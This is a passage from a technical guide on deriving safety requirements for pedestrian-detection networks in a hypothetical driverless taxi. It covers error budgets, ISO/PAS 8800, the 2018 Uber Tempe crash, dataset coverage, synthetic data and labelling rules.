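If the share of the network's misses that the lidar catches drops from 99% to 90%, the requirement on the network becomes ten times stricter. A small overlap between the network's failures and the lidar's is enough to cause this drop. Suppose that one in eleven of the network's misses happens in conditions that also defeat the lidar, such as dense spray behind a bus, and that the lidar catches 99% of the others. The lidar then catches 10/11 × 99%, or exactly 90%, of all the network's misses.

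The company also has to measure what share of the pedestrians missed by the camera the lidar detects. Even if the lidar detects 99% of all pedestrians, this share may be much smaller, because the pedestrians the camera misses are often the difficult ones. Measuring it requires tests that record both layers in the same encounters.

Werling and colleagues describe several such shared causes. Radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. They suggest training the networks for different sensors on separate datasets to make shared errors less likely.

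They also show how much redundancy can help. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, three sensors miss none, one and two of them, respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. With cautious estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 for the three probabilities of a miss, and independent errors, the combination fails in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Three rather ordinary sensors would almost meet the taxi's budget of 10⁻⁵, but this result depends on their errors being independent.

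The table above simplifies by assigning the whole budget to missed pedestrians, but planning and brakes can fail too. If the company reserved half of the 10⁻⁵ for those failures, each figure for the network would halve, for example from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

#### What counts as a miss

A budget of one miss in 1,000 means little until someone defines a miss. The camera may record dozens of images of the same pedestrian, and a network that overlooks her in one image and finds her in the next has probably done its job. If it finds her only when she is five metres away, it has failed, even though a test of single images might count many successes. The budget applies to encounters, so the requirement needs a distance by which the network must have detected the pedestrian:

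distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + speed × delay + margin

At 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of one metre, this gives about 22 metres. The requirement could then read: "On dry roads at up to 50 km/h, the network shall detect a pedestrian in the taxi's path from at least 22 metres away in all but one of 10,000 encounters." This uses the stricter budget, which seems sensible until the company has evidence that the two layers rarely fail together.

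A network could meet this requirement by reporting a pedestrian everywhere, so the company also has to limit false alarms. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system may brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers covered 600 billion kilometres a year and had 200,000 such collisions, the limit would be one false braking in three million kilometres. This limit is cautious because most false brakings do not lead to a collision. The two requirements conflict, since a network that reports a pedestrian on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but make the car brake more often for shadows.

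### The gap before ISO/PAS 8800

The taxi's budgets were easy to calculate because the example has one hazard, two layers and convenient numbers. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, assumes this step has already been done. Its users are supposed to start with error rates already derived from the vehicle's risk target under the two older standards and assigned to the AI component. The BMW team says the older standards provide no method for doing this for a Level 3 system. ISO 21448 recommends such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it.

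The gap matters less up to Level 2 because a driver can correct most errors. A lane-keeping assistant might be acceptable with one failure per 1,000 hours, and a company can demonstrate that rate by driving the whole car, without a separate failure rate for each component. The objection refers to Level 3, but it presumably applies even more to a driverless taxi.

Putze and colleagues support part of this criticism. They point out that the binding clauses of ISO 21448 do not require anyone to quantify risk, although most of its suggested principles for acceptance criteria are quantitative. A company could comply by assessing risk only qualitatively and have no number to give its network engineers.

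#### BMW's alternative

The BMW team provisionally assigns each hazardous scenario a share of the risk target and designs a system with redundant parts. It then lists everything that varies in that system, such as the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle. The team runs experiments on a test track to find which conditions affect these quantities, and uses recordings from customers' cars to find how often the conditions occur. It combines all of this in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and how the probabilities of some depend on the values of others (not a neural network). A computer draws many thousands of random encounters from this model, calculates the speed of any collision and estimates the injuries.

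The worked example shows why this can be better than dividing a budget by hand. For the car standing partly in the lane, the first simulation gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ severe or fatal injuries per encounter. At one encounter per 50 hours, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or seven times the illustrative limit for all scenarios together. With the three-sensor vote and independent errors, the system misses the obstacle completely in only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Most of the injuries must therefore have come from late detections, which a budget based only on hits and misses would have left out.

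The simulation also showed that most of the risk came from encounters at high speed, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. They did not have to improve any network. The taxi company might similarly find that driving more slowly past parked cars is cheaper than reducing its network's misses tenfold.

BMW's product drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A city taxi faces far more kinds of encounter, and the approach would need a separate model for each. The published numbers are illustrative, so readers cannot check how close the real system came to its target. Experts still have to decide which variables depend on which, and the team concedes that no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

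#### What can be said for the standard

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves vehicle-level hazards to the older standards, so the objection seems to apply more to ISO 21448. The work is also more iterative than the objection suggests. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to battery monitoring, meeting the requirements on an AI system takes repeated feedback between that system and the safety concept of the surrounding system. If the taxi's network cannot reach 10⁻⁴, its engineers can ask for a better second layer.

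Users of the standard derive requirements from several sources, including the conditions in which the network will work, an analysis of how it can fail, and weaknesses found in operation. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) apply this approach to a component that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. One resulting requirement allows at most one false classification in ten hours. Another, which a limit on misses alone would not have produced, makes the car alert the driver and slow down if the component's confidence falls below 0.80.

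However, the team does not derive its numbers from a risk target. It picks them first and proposes to test afterwards whether the whole system stays below, for example, one undesired event in a million kilometres. If it does not, the engineers tighten the thresholds and test again. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one in 1,000 kilometres, so to meet that target, no more than one in 1,000 of these errors may lead to an undesired event. Someone still has to show that the system stays within this limit, which is the kind of calculation the BMW team found missing.

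### A missing requirement in Tempe

None of these methods helps with a hazard that the engineers have left out. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental software, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a detailed timeline.

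The software classified objects as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crossing. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

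| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
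| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph (71 km/h), the car could have stopped within about 28 metres of starting to brake at 7 m/s², the software's limit. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash. It then delayed braking for another second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. The car was still travelling at about 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

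More than five seconds before the crash, the system would already have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors had detected something. The software might even have predicted her path if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, because it could infer from a person's speed that they were crossing once it had tracked them for long enough. But without a requirement to handle people who cross outside crosswalks, the design depended on correct, stable classification.

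Uber knew that people crossed the road in this way. It trained its operators to expect it, the operators told investigators that they saw it routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. More recordings would hardly have helped, because the company already had this knowledge but had not applied it to the software's design.

The car also had no working backup system. Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it took control, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the others. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who looked down for about five of the last six seconds.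 The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. The taxi company could write a requirement that depends even less on classification: the software shall use the recorded positions of any object moving towards the taxi's lane to predict its path, whatever its class.

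## Planning and collecting data to cover the operating conditions

The taxi's network has to detect a pedestrian from at least 22 metres away in all but one of every 10,000 encounters. Whether it can do so depends largely on its training images, so the company has to set requirements for the data as well as for the network.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), also from Qualcomm, describes the six stages into which ISO/PAS 8800 divides dataset work. The team first derives requirements for the data from the network's safety requirements and the ODD. It then designs the dataset, choosing the sensors, the sources of data and the information to store with each image, such as the time and the weather. Implementation consists of recording, generating and labelling the data. In verification, the team checks whether the finished dataset meets its written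 requirements, and in validation, whether it is suitable for its purpose. For example, if the taxi company requires recordings from every district and its crews make all of them on Sunday mornings, the dataset passes verification but should fail validation. In the last stage, maintenance, the team keeps the dataset up to date while the taxis are in service.

ISO/PAS 8800 also names nine safety properties of a dataset. The failures in this table are invented.

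| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The labels are precise enough | Boxes cut off pedestrians' legs |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD and the dangerous situations in it | There are no images taken at night |
| Correctness | The data match the real things they stand for | Simulated pedestrians cast no shadows |
| Independence | No information passes between training and test data | The same pedestrian appears in both |
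| Integrity | Storage and processing do not corrupt the data | A conversion program swaps red and blue |
| Representativeness | Conditions are about as common in the data as on the road | A rainy city has almost no rain in its dataset |
| Temporality | The data are recent enough | The images are older than the city's rental scooters |
| Traceability | Engineers can reconstruct where the data came from and how they used them | Nobody knows which camera took an image |
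| Verifiability | Someone can check the data objectively against the requirements | The images carry no record of the rainfall |

Datasets are often incomplete for mundane reasons. The taxi's ODD includes lit streets at night, but if the survey cars drive only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in summer, the dataset will contain no night scenes. Testing on other images from the same drives would not reveal this gap. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023) report in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* that KITTI, one of the best-known public driving datasets, contains only sunny and cloudy daytime scenes.

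Abbaspour and colleagues checked the documentation of KITTI and two larger public datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, against the nine properties. They found explicit evidence of integrity and correctness but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. A company therefore cannot use the documentation of the two larger datasets to rule out gaps in them, though the partial evidence does not prove that gaps exist.

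### A hazard analysis of the dataset

Developers can find gaps before recording any data by using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. It assumes that hazards come from deviations from what the designers intended. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that a group of experts from different fields looks for these deviations using guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the method from the finished machine to the development of the neural network, including data collection.

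For the taxi, one intention is that the training data contain pedestrians on lit streets at night. The guide word "no" turns this into "no night-time pedestrians", an example also used by Abbaspour and colleagues. The experts then ask how this could happen. The crews might work only day shifts, or they might drive at night but a program that removes poor images deletes most of the dark ones. Next, the experts follow the consequences along the causal chain of ISO 21448. The network generalises badly to people under street lamps, a person crosses at night, the network misses them and the taxi does not brake. Finally, the experts add measures, in this case night shifts, a check of what the program deletes and a minimum number of night-time pedestrians.

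Other guide words lead to less obvious problems with the same intention:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Very few children at night | Night shifts start at 10 p.m. | Start recording at dusk |
| More | Thousands of nearly identical images of one group | The car waited at a red light | Count each person once |
| Wrong | Images taken at dusk carry the tag "night" | The camera's clock is an hour off | Compare the tag with the light sensor |

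The method takes a lot of work and depends on the participants' judgement. They are unlikely to come up with "no low umbrellas" unless umbrellas are already on their list of intentions. A fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, can supply some of the missing entries, but only for accidents that someone has already imagined.

### Requirements that only count images

The measures from such an analysis should become part of the dataset's requirements. However, the example requirements in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* are much cruder than its hazard analysis would suggest. One requires a test dataset of at least 2,200 frames, and another requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all annotated. In the paper's test cases, a dataset of 11,000 annotated images passes and one of 9,000 fails.

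The minimum of 10,000 images is easy to check but provides almost no evidence of safety. A camera that takes 30 images a second records that many in under six minutes, so a short drive down one sunny street would meet the requirement, but 9,000 images from every part of the ODD would not. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are enough to characterise the ODD, but the paper does not show how they could calculate this. A third requirement allows up to 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden in an image. Because this is only an upper limit, a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet it.

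Diviš and colleagues made a similar complaint about public datasets, whose creators tend to compare hours of driving and numbers of images. They asked instead what a car needs to detect to brake in time. With a deceleration of 7 m/s² and no delay before braking, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 93 metres from 130 km/h. Most of the six datasets they examined had too few labelled objects at the longer distances, partly because the annotators left out objects that looked very small. In nuScenes, 9.55% of the data came from scenes in which hardly anything moved, such as waiting at a junction, which increases the number of images but adds very little useful training data.

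A better requirement for the taxi might read: "The training data shall contain at least 2,000 different pedestrians on lit streets at night, from at least 30 nights and all districts, including at least 200 children and 200 people more than half hidden." The numbers are illustrative, and no formula converts a limit of one miss in 10,000 into a number of pedestrians. The engineers can train the network on increasing shares of the data. If its errors on night-time pedestrians are still falling as it nears the full set, the minimum is probably too low.

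### Measuring coverage

Written requirements like this one work for a few conditions at a time. To see how well the data cover all of them together, the company can describe each recorded pedestrian by six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night on a lit street | 3 |
| Rain | None, light, moderate | 3 |
| Place | Marked crossing, junction, tram stop, elsewhere | 4 |
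| Pedestrian | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person with a bicycle, person under an umbrella | 5 |
| Distance | Up to 15 m, 15 to 30 m, over 30 m | 3 |
| Share of the body hidden | None, up to a third, up to two thirds, more | 4 |

The six attributes have 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 combinations of values, too many to collect one by one. A common compromise is to require the data to include every pair of values from different attributes, such as "child" with "night" or "moderate rain" with "tram stop". There are only 200 such pairs, found by multiplying the numbers of values in each of the 15 pairs of attributes and adding the products (3 × 3 + 3 × 4 + …).

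Each sample covers 15 of these pairs, so a small set can cover all 200. The set needs at least 20 samples, because the five kinds of pedestrian and the four kinds of place form 20 pairs, and each sample contains only one of them. Engineers call such a set a covering array, and several free programs construct them. These programs have to leave out impossible combinations. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), two of 36 combinations are invalid, and nine test cases cover all the valid pairs.

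For data that already exist, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as a fraction:

coverage = (pairs that appear in the data) ÷ (all valid pairs)

If the taxi's recordings contain 170 of the 200 pairs, their coverage is 85%. A second measure is the percentage of pairs encountered in operation that are absent from the training data. If the taxis encounter 180 different pairs in their first month and nine are absent, the result is 9 ÷ 180, or 5%. This second measure is often more useful because a missing pair matters only if it occurs on the road.

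#### What pair coverage misses

Data can cover every pair of values and still miss dangerous combinations of three. For example, the data may include a child at night, a child in moderate rain and an adult in moderate rain at night, but no child in moderate rain at night. The six attributes form 962 triples of values. Each sample contains 20 triples, so 20 samples cover at most 400, or 42%. Covering every triple takes at least 80 samples.

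For ordinary software, it may be enough to test combinations of two or three factors. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) cites a review of 15 years of medical device recalls, in which tests of all pairs could have detected 97% of the defects and tests of all triples 99%. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that this approach assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. That assumption is much less certain for a neural network. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a detector whose output changed with a vehicle's type and colour, and with the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, which hardly any ODD lists, although all objects stayed in the same place.

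Covering arrays also come from the design of experiments, where a single run can be enough to reveal a fault. A network usually learns little from a single example, so the company would need many different people for each pair. Pair coverage is worth checking by hand even when it is used for testing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental braking system, reports that 25 scenarios cover all pairs for one of its requirements. But its list has six types of pedestrian and five crossing angles, which form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios are enough only if some pairs are excluded.

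Finally, coverage depends on the list of attributes. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) distinguishes how much of the ODD the recordings cover from how much of the recordings fits the listed categories. If 3% of the taxi's scenes fit none of them, for example because someone is carrying a mattress across the road, the list is incomplete.

#### Proportions

One image of a child at night counts as much towards pair coverage as 10,000 images. Proportions therefore need a separate check, which European aviation regulators already expect for learned systems. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a procedure for it. For each attribute, engineers first determine how often each value should occur, preferably from real data and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or expert opinion. They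 then compare these target shares P with the shares Q in the dataset using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Stefani and colleagues suggest calling values below 0.05 excellent, up to 0.15 good, and 0.5 or more a failure. They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because it does not suit very large datasets.

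Suppose 90% of the taxi's operating hours are dry, 8% have light rain and 2% have moderate rain, but the shares in the dataset are 97%, 2.5% and 0.5%. Then D is about 0.053, which still counts as "good" even though the dataset has only a quarter of the moderate rain it should have. If a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving were missing altogether, D would be about 0.006, which counts as excellent. This happens because the formula weights each value by its frequency. D can show that a dataset broadly resembles the city, but it barely changes when the dataset lacks the rare conditions that matter most for safety.

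Stefani and colleagues require a second check for missing combinations after the check of proportions, because new data would change the combinations. But filling in the missing combinations also changes the proportions, so the team has to repeat both checks. For training data, exact proportions may not be desirable. The taxi company has good reasons to collect a larger share of rainy driving than the city's weather would give it, as long as it keeps a representative set for estimating how often the network will fail.

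### The long tail in kilometres

The two checks apply to conditions that someone has listed and that occur reasonably often, so they are of little help with the long tail. Suppose a certain event, such as a person in a dinosaur costume crossing the road, happens once per million kilometres, and the company has recorded 500,000 km. The probability that the recordings do not contain it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

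or 61%. For a 95% chance of recording the event at least once, the company would have to drive about three million kilometres, and it could then expect only three examples.

The company could ignore this event if it were the only rare one, but suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event that each occur once per million kilometres. The recordings would then contain about 390 kinds and lack about 610. In service, the taxis would meet one of the missing kinds every 1,650 km on average. A fleet of 100 taxis that each drive 200 km a day would do so about twelve times a day. Even if the company doubled the recordings to a million kilometres, the taxis would still meet an unrecorded kind every 2,700 km on average.

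The company does not know how many kinds of event there are, but it can estimate this rate with the Good-Turing method, dividing the number of kinds it has recorded exactly once by the distance driven. In the example, that would be about 300 kinds in 500,000 km, or again roughly one per 1,650 km. The estimate assumes that the recordings come from the same conditions as the later service and that people can agree on what counts as a kind of event.

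*SCOUT* (2025) presents a tool for assessing coverage and acknowledges that covering every unsafe event is usually impractical. The aim is therefore to focus on the most important gaps.

### Filling the gaps

If the checks show that the taxi's data contain almost no children in moderate rain at night, the simplest remedy is to send out cars to record more of these scenes. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, describe how to plan such drives. They compare the ODD that the data should cover with the conditions in existing recordings, choose places and times where the missing conditions are likely to occur, and repeat this until the coverage is adequate.

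Targeted collection works well for scenery, fairly well for weather and poorly for the people the network has to detect. Engineers can find tram crossings, narrow junctions and cobbled streets on a public map such as OpenStreetMap. Weather forecasts help with rain, though less precisely. If moderate rain at night makes up 1% of operating hours, crews who go out only on rainy nights collect it up to 100 times as fast as crews who drive at random. Kroth and colleagues rate temporary roadworks and moving road users as hard to plan, so crews have to record them when they come across them. To record children, crews can do little more than wait near a swimming pool or a cinema in the early evening.

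#### Selection from a fleet

Once a company has many cars on the road, it can record their normal driving and select the useful moments. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual loop, known in the industry as a data flywheel. Software flags probable errors in the fleet's recordings, annotators label them, and engineers retrain the network and install the improved version in the cars. Selection programs can also search recordings by map location or by a written description such as "child in the rain", using networks that place images and text in a common numerical space.

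Fleets this large can record even rare events many times. By early 2026, according to the same survey, Tesla had collected data from more than nine billion miles of supervised driving, and Waymo from more than 100 million miles without a driver. An event that happens once per million kilometres would occur about 14,000 times in the first distance and 160 times in the second. The difficulty is then finding the event in a mass of ordinary driving, and the company's software may not detect the errors that matter.

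A common rule is to select images for which the network gives low confidence. If a taxi's camera network misses a child and reports an empty road with high confidence, this rule does not select the image. Lidar can help identify such images by detecting objects that are missing from the camera network's output. Hard braking is another useful signal. Neither catches an error that affects both sensors and has no immediate consequences. These methods also require a fleet already on the road, so a new company can use them only with supervised test cars or another company's data.

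#### Augmentation

Augmentation is much cheaper. Engineers alter existing images, for example by mirroring them, changing their brightness or adding noise, and adjust the labels where necessary. This makes the network less dependent on details such as camera exposure. But augmentation is a poor way to fill the gap in the taxi's data. A darkened daytime picture of a child still has daytime shadows and lacks the glare of headlights on a wet road, and every altered copy shows the same child in the same coat. Some changes also introduce errors. Mirroring, for example, can put traffic on the wrong side of the road.

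### What synthetic data add

Synthetic data can, in principle, fill any gap in a dataset. A simulator such as CARLA or a game engine can render a child at night in the rain at any distance, and it can label the images automatically because the child's position is already known. Newer methods reconstruct real streets from recordings and render them from other positions, or generate videos with networks called world models. Safety engineers have to check whether a network trained on such images performs better on real ones.

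Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, tested this with 13 detection networks. They recorded village roads in Henan Province and built similar scenes in a game engine, with the same image size and frame rate. They trained each network on 4,200 real images, either alone or with 2,100 or 4,200 synthetic images added, and tested it on 517 real images. The results for the larger networks are shown below as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

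| Network | Real only | With 2,100 synthetic images | With 4,200 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| YOLO26m | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| YOLOv5mu | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |

Zhu and colleagues trained 13 detection networks with real data alone and with two shares of synthetic data. With the smaller share, five networks scored higher than with real data alone, seven scored lower and one was unchanged, and the average fell slightly. With the larger share, 12 of the 13 got worse. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data improves detection, and their best single result does come from the smaller share. They trained the versions that used only real data on a different computer, possibly with different batch sizes, so score differences of one or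 two hundredths may have little to do with the data.

The experiment also shows little about rare objects, for which synthetic data should be most valuable. With the smaller synthetic share, the five networks in the table scored 0.92 to 0.95 on cars but only 0.02 to 0.47 on railings. The paper breaks down results by object type only for this mix, so readers cannot tell whether the synthetic railings helped.

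There is no reason to expect one ratio of synthetic to real images to be best for all tasks. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), an experiment with crop images, seven synthetic images per real one gave the best result, and the synthetic data did harm only above about 22 to one.

#### Choosing synthetic scenes by their effect

The choice of scenes may matter more than their number. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, used end-to-end driving networks. The researchers started with about 85,000 real scenes and a pool of 384,000 synthetic ones, and used the following loop to select from the pool:

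1. Sort the scenes into 64 groups of similar situations.
2. Train the driving network and measure how well it drives in each group.
3. Estimate which groups would benefit most from more data.
4. Add synthetic scenes that resemble the failures, then train again.

Each synthetic scene gets a priority:

priority = (1 + expected gain of the group) × (1 − driving score) × similarity

When gains and similarities are equal, synthetic scenes for a failure with a driving score of 0.2 get eight times the priority of those for a scene with a score of 0.9.

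The team tested two driving networks on an ordinary benchmark and a hard one. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | TransFuser, hard | DiffusionDrive, hard | TransFuser, ordinary | DiffusionDrive, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes only | 24.4 | 27.5 | 81.5 | 84.2 |
| Plus 237,000 unselected synthetic scenes | 30.2 | 32.6 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Plus 100,000 selected synthetic scenes | 33.3 | 33.5 | 84.5 | 85.9 |

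Synthetic data clearly helped here, and selection let the researchers use less than half as much. In the cleanest comparison, with the amount fixed at 50,000 synthetic scenes, DiffusionDrive scored 29.5 on the hard benchmark when they sampled the scenes uniformly and 32.4 when they used their loop.

The large gains on the hard benchmark should be interpreted cautiously because it has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones. The synthetic test scenes were made with the same kind of reconstruction as the synthetic training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar images. On the ordinary benchmark, which has 12,146 real scenes, synthetic data added three points for one network and fewer than two for the other, and selected scenes did no better than the larger unselected set. This is evidence of a modest benefit on real roads at a lower cost.

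#### Domain mismatch

When synthetic images worsen a network's performance, the usual explanation is domain mismatch. Rendered images have slightly wrong textures, shadows and noise, and a network can come to rely on these details. The larger the synthetic share of the training data, the more the network's parameters fit rendered images instead of real ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that synthetic images harmed RT-DETR-L most because it relates all parts of an image to each other, which may make it more sensitive to such differences. Their experiment does not test this explanation.

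Synthetic scenes can also differ from real ones in the traffic situations they contain, and photorealistic rendering would not correct this. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares scenes from the simulator CARLA with real ones from the Argoverse dataset. A complicated pattern with four road users at a junction made up 8.2% of the real scenes but 0.3% of the simulated ones, whereas one car following another was more common in the simulator.

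Real data can also have a domain mismatch. Kroth and colleagues warn that a network trained on images from cars may work less well on a truck or tram, whose cameras sit higher. If the taxi company mounts its cameras on the roof but buys recordings made from behind the windscreen, the domains will differ even if the streets and weather match perfectly. Recording with the taxi's own sensors avoids this mismatch, which is a strong reason to collect at least some of the data that way.

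One countermeasure is domain randomisation. Rather than aim for realism, engineers vary the lighting, textures, backgrounds and positions in the synthetic images so widely that real conditions should fall somewhere within the range. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, also reports that adding even a few real images to a synthetic dataset can improve detection substantially. But it argues that the gap between synthetic and real images will probably never close completely, because engineers can't model variation they haven't anticipated.

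The taxi company can still add synthetic images of children on rainy nights in small batches and keep them only if the network gets better at detecting real children in those conditions. But the company wanted synthetic images because it has few real ones, and that leaves it little to test on. If it has recorded 20 such children and the network's misses fall from four to two, the improvement could easily be chance. Even a company that relies on synthetic data for rare situations therefore has to keep collecting real examples of them.

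## Labelling the data and keeping test data separate

Recordings of real children on rainy nights are of little use until someone labels the children in them. The company uses these labels both to train the network and to count its errors, so a labelling mistake can make the network worse and also hide the damage. Leakage between the training and test data also makes test results misleading. For example, if the test images closely resemble the training images, the network may do well only because it has memorized the training images.

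### Rules for hard cases

A labelling specification is a set of written rules for the people who mark the images. They need it mainly for unclear cases, such as road workers, people on scooters and faces on advertisements. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes and sorted the labelling problems they described into 18 types. One expert recalled doubts about whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. A companion paper on labelling rules, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a team unsure whether a construction worker is a pedestrian.

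The taxi company might settle such cases as follows. The rules are invented.

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian, with the note "bicycle" |
| Person riding a bicycle or scooter | Rider, a separate class |
| Road worker | Pedestrian |
| Person partly hidden by a parked car | Box around the whole body, with the share hidden |
| Person under a low umbrella | Pedestrian, with the umbrella outside the box |
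| Reflection in a shop window, person on a poster | Not a pedestrian, but marked as a "false person" |
| Distant crowd without distinguishable people | "Ignore" region, which tests leave out |

These choices should depend on how the rest of the car uses the network's output. For example, many systems use the point where a person's feet touch the road to estimate how far away that person is. Suppose the camera is 1.8 metres above a flat road, and a parked car hides the lowest 0.9 metres of a person standing 15 metres away. If the box contains only the visible part, its lower edge is where the feet of someone 30 metres away would appear. A network that learned from such boxes could make the taxi brake far too late. A box around the whole body avoids this, but the labellers have to guess where the feet are.

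Ignore regions are convenient but slightly risky. KITTI calls them "don't care" regions, and it also sets a minimum height of 25 pixels for labelled objects. The taxi's network must detect a pedestrian by the time they are 22 metres away. At that distance, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall would be 77 pixels tall and a child one metre tall would be 45 pixels tall. KITTI's minimum would therefore be harmless for this requirement, but a labeller who may ignore anything unclear could still leave out a blurred child in front of the taxi. To prevent this, the company can forbid ignore regions in the taxi's path within, say, 40 metres.

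Hard cases also become easier if labellers answer smaller questions. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI and replaced "Is this a pedestrian?" with "Is this a real human?" and "What is the person doing?" The first question helps rule out posters and statues, and the second helps rule out riders and people sitting down. Eleven people answered each question, and the team multiplied the shares of answers consistent with a pedestrian. If ten of the eleven see a real human and eight see someone standing or walking, the result is 10/11 × 8/11, or about 0.66. This soft label records the uncertainty that a plain "yes" would omit. But the two questions took 57 seconds of labelling time per box, compared with 38 for the single question.

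No specification will cover everything, and one expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues considered it contradictory to ask for guidelines that are concise but include every detail. Teams therefore revise their rules when they meet new cases, and have to send finished batches back for correction. If they don't correct those batches, two identical scooter riders can have different labels because one was recorded before a rule changed and the other after. The company should store the version of the rules with each label so that it can find the old ones. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) advises taking a small but varied sample through the whole process, from labelling to evaluation, as early as possible. This can reveal many gaps in the rules at little expense.

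### Labels from people, sensors and networks

Drawing boxes by hand is slow. In the KITTI experiment, each box took about 44 seconds. At that rate, labelling 100,000 pedestrians would take more than 1,200 hours, not counting the time needed to check the boxes. Budgets for checking are often tight too. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that fixing errors caused by a low budget had cost three times as much as labelling properly would have.

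Another sensor can supply some of the labels. For example, a program can take a pedestrian's position from the lidar and project it into the camera image. This requires well-aligned sensors with synchronised clocks. If the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the labelled box will be half a metre away from a cyclist crossing at 18 km/h.

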